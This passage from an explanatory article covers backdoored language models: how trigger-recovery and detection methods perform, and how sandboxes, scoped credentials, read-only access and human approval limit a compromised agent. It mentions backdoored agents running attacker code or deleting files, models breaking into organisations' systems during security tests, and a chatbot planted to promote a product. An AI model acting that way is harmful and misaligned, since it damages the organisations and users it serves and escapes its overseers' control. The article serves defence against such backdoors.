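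One of their backdoors responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Prompts with this trigger scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and prompts that nearly matched it scored 3.7 above. For a backdoor that required two conditions at once, the figures were only 7.0 and 3.7. The method ranked prompts related to the trigger well above chance in all eight backdoored models. However, the team had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The method would probably miss Marrowby's backdoor if none of the defender's prompts mentioned lighthouses.

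Other attempts to recover triggers have been less successful. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify triggers based on meaning when they already knew what the backdoor did, but succeeded only with toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark of detection methods, found that some could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor, and searching for it was more likely to turn up jailbreaks. A user can switch to another model if one is flagged, but a developer who wants to repair the data still has to find the poison.

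### Limiting what an agent can do

NIST recommends treating a model as an untrusted component and designing the surrounding system to reduce the harm a malicious output can do. This works even if every detector has failed.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists safeguards for agents, including credentials that cover only the current task, read-only file access, sandboxes (isolated environments for running code) and human approval for risky actions. A backdoored agent can't delete read-only files, and offline backups limit the damage if it deletes others. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted made an agent run an attacker's code. That code could do much less in a sandbox with no internet access and no passwords to steal.

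Software has to enforce these limits, because written instructions may fail. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that models with no known backdoor had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding had left it switched on. The same analysis cites a survey of 82 public agent configurations, none of which enabled the sandbox.

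Restrictions on actions do nothing about false claims or bias. A chatbot needs no file access or passwords to recommend Marrowby tea.
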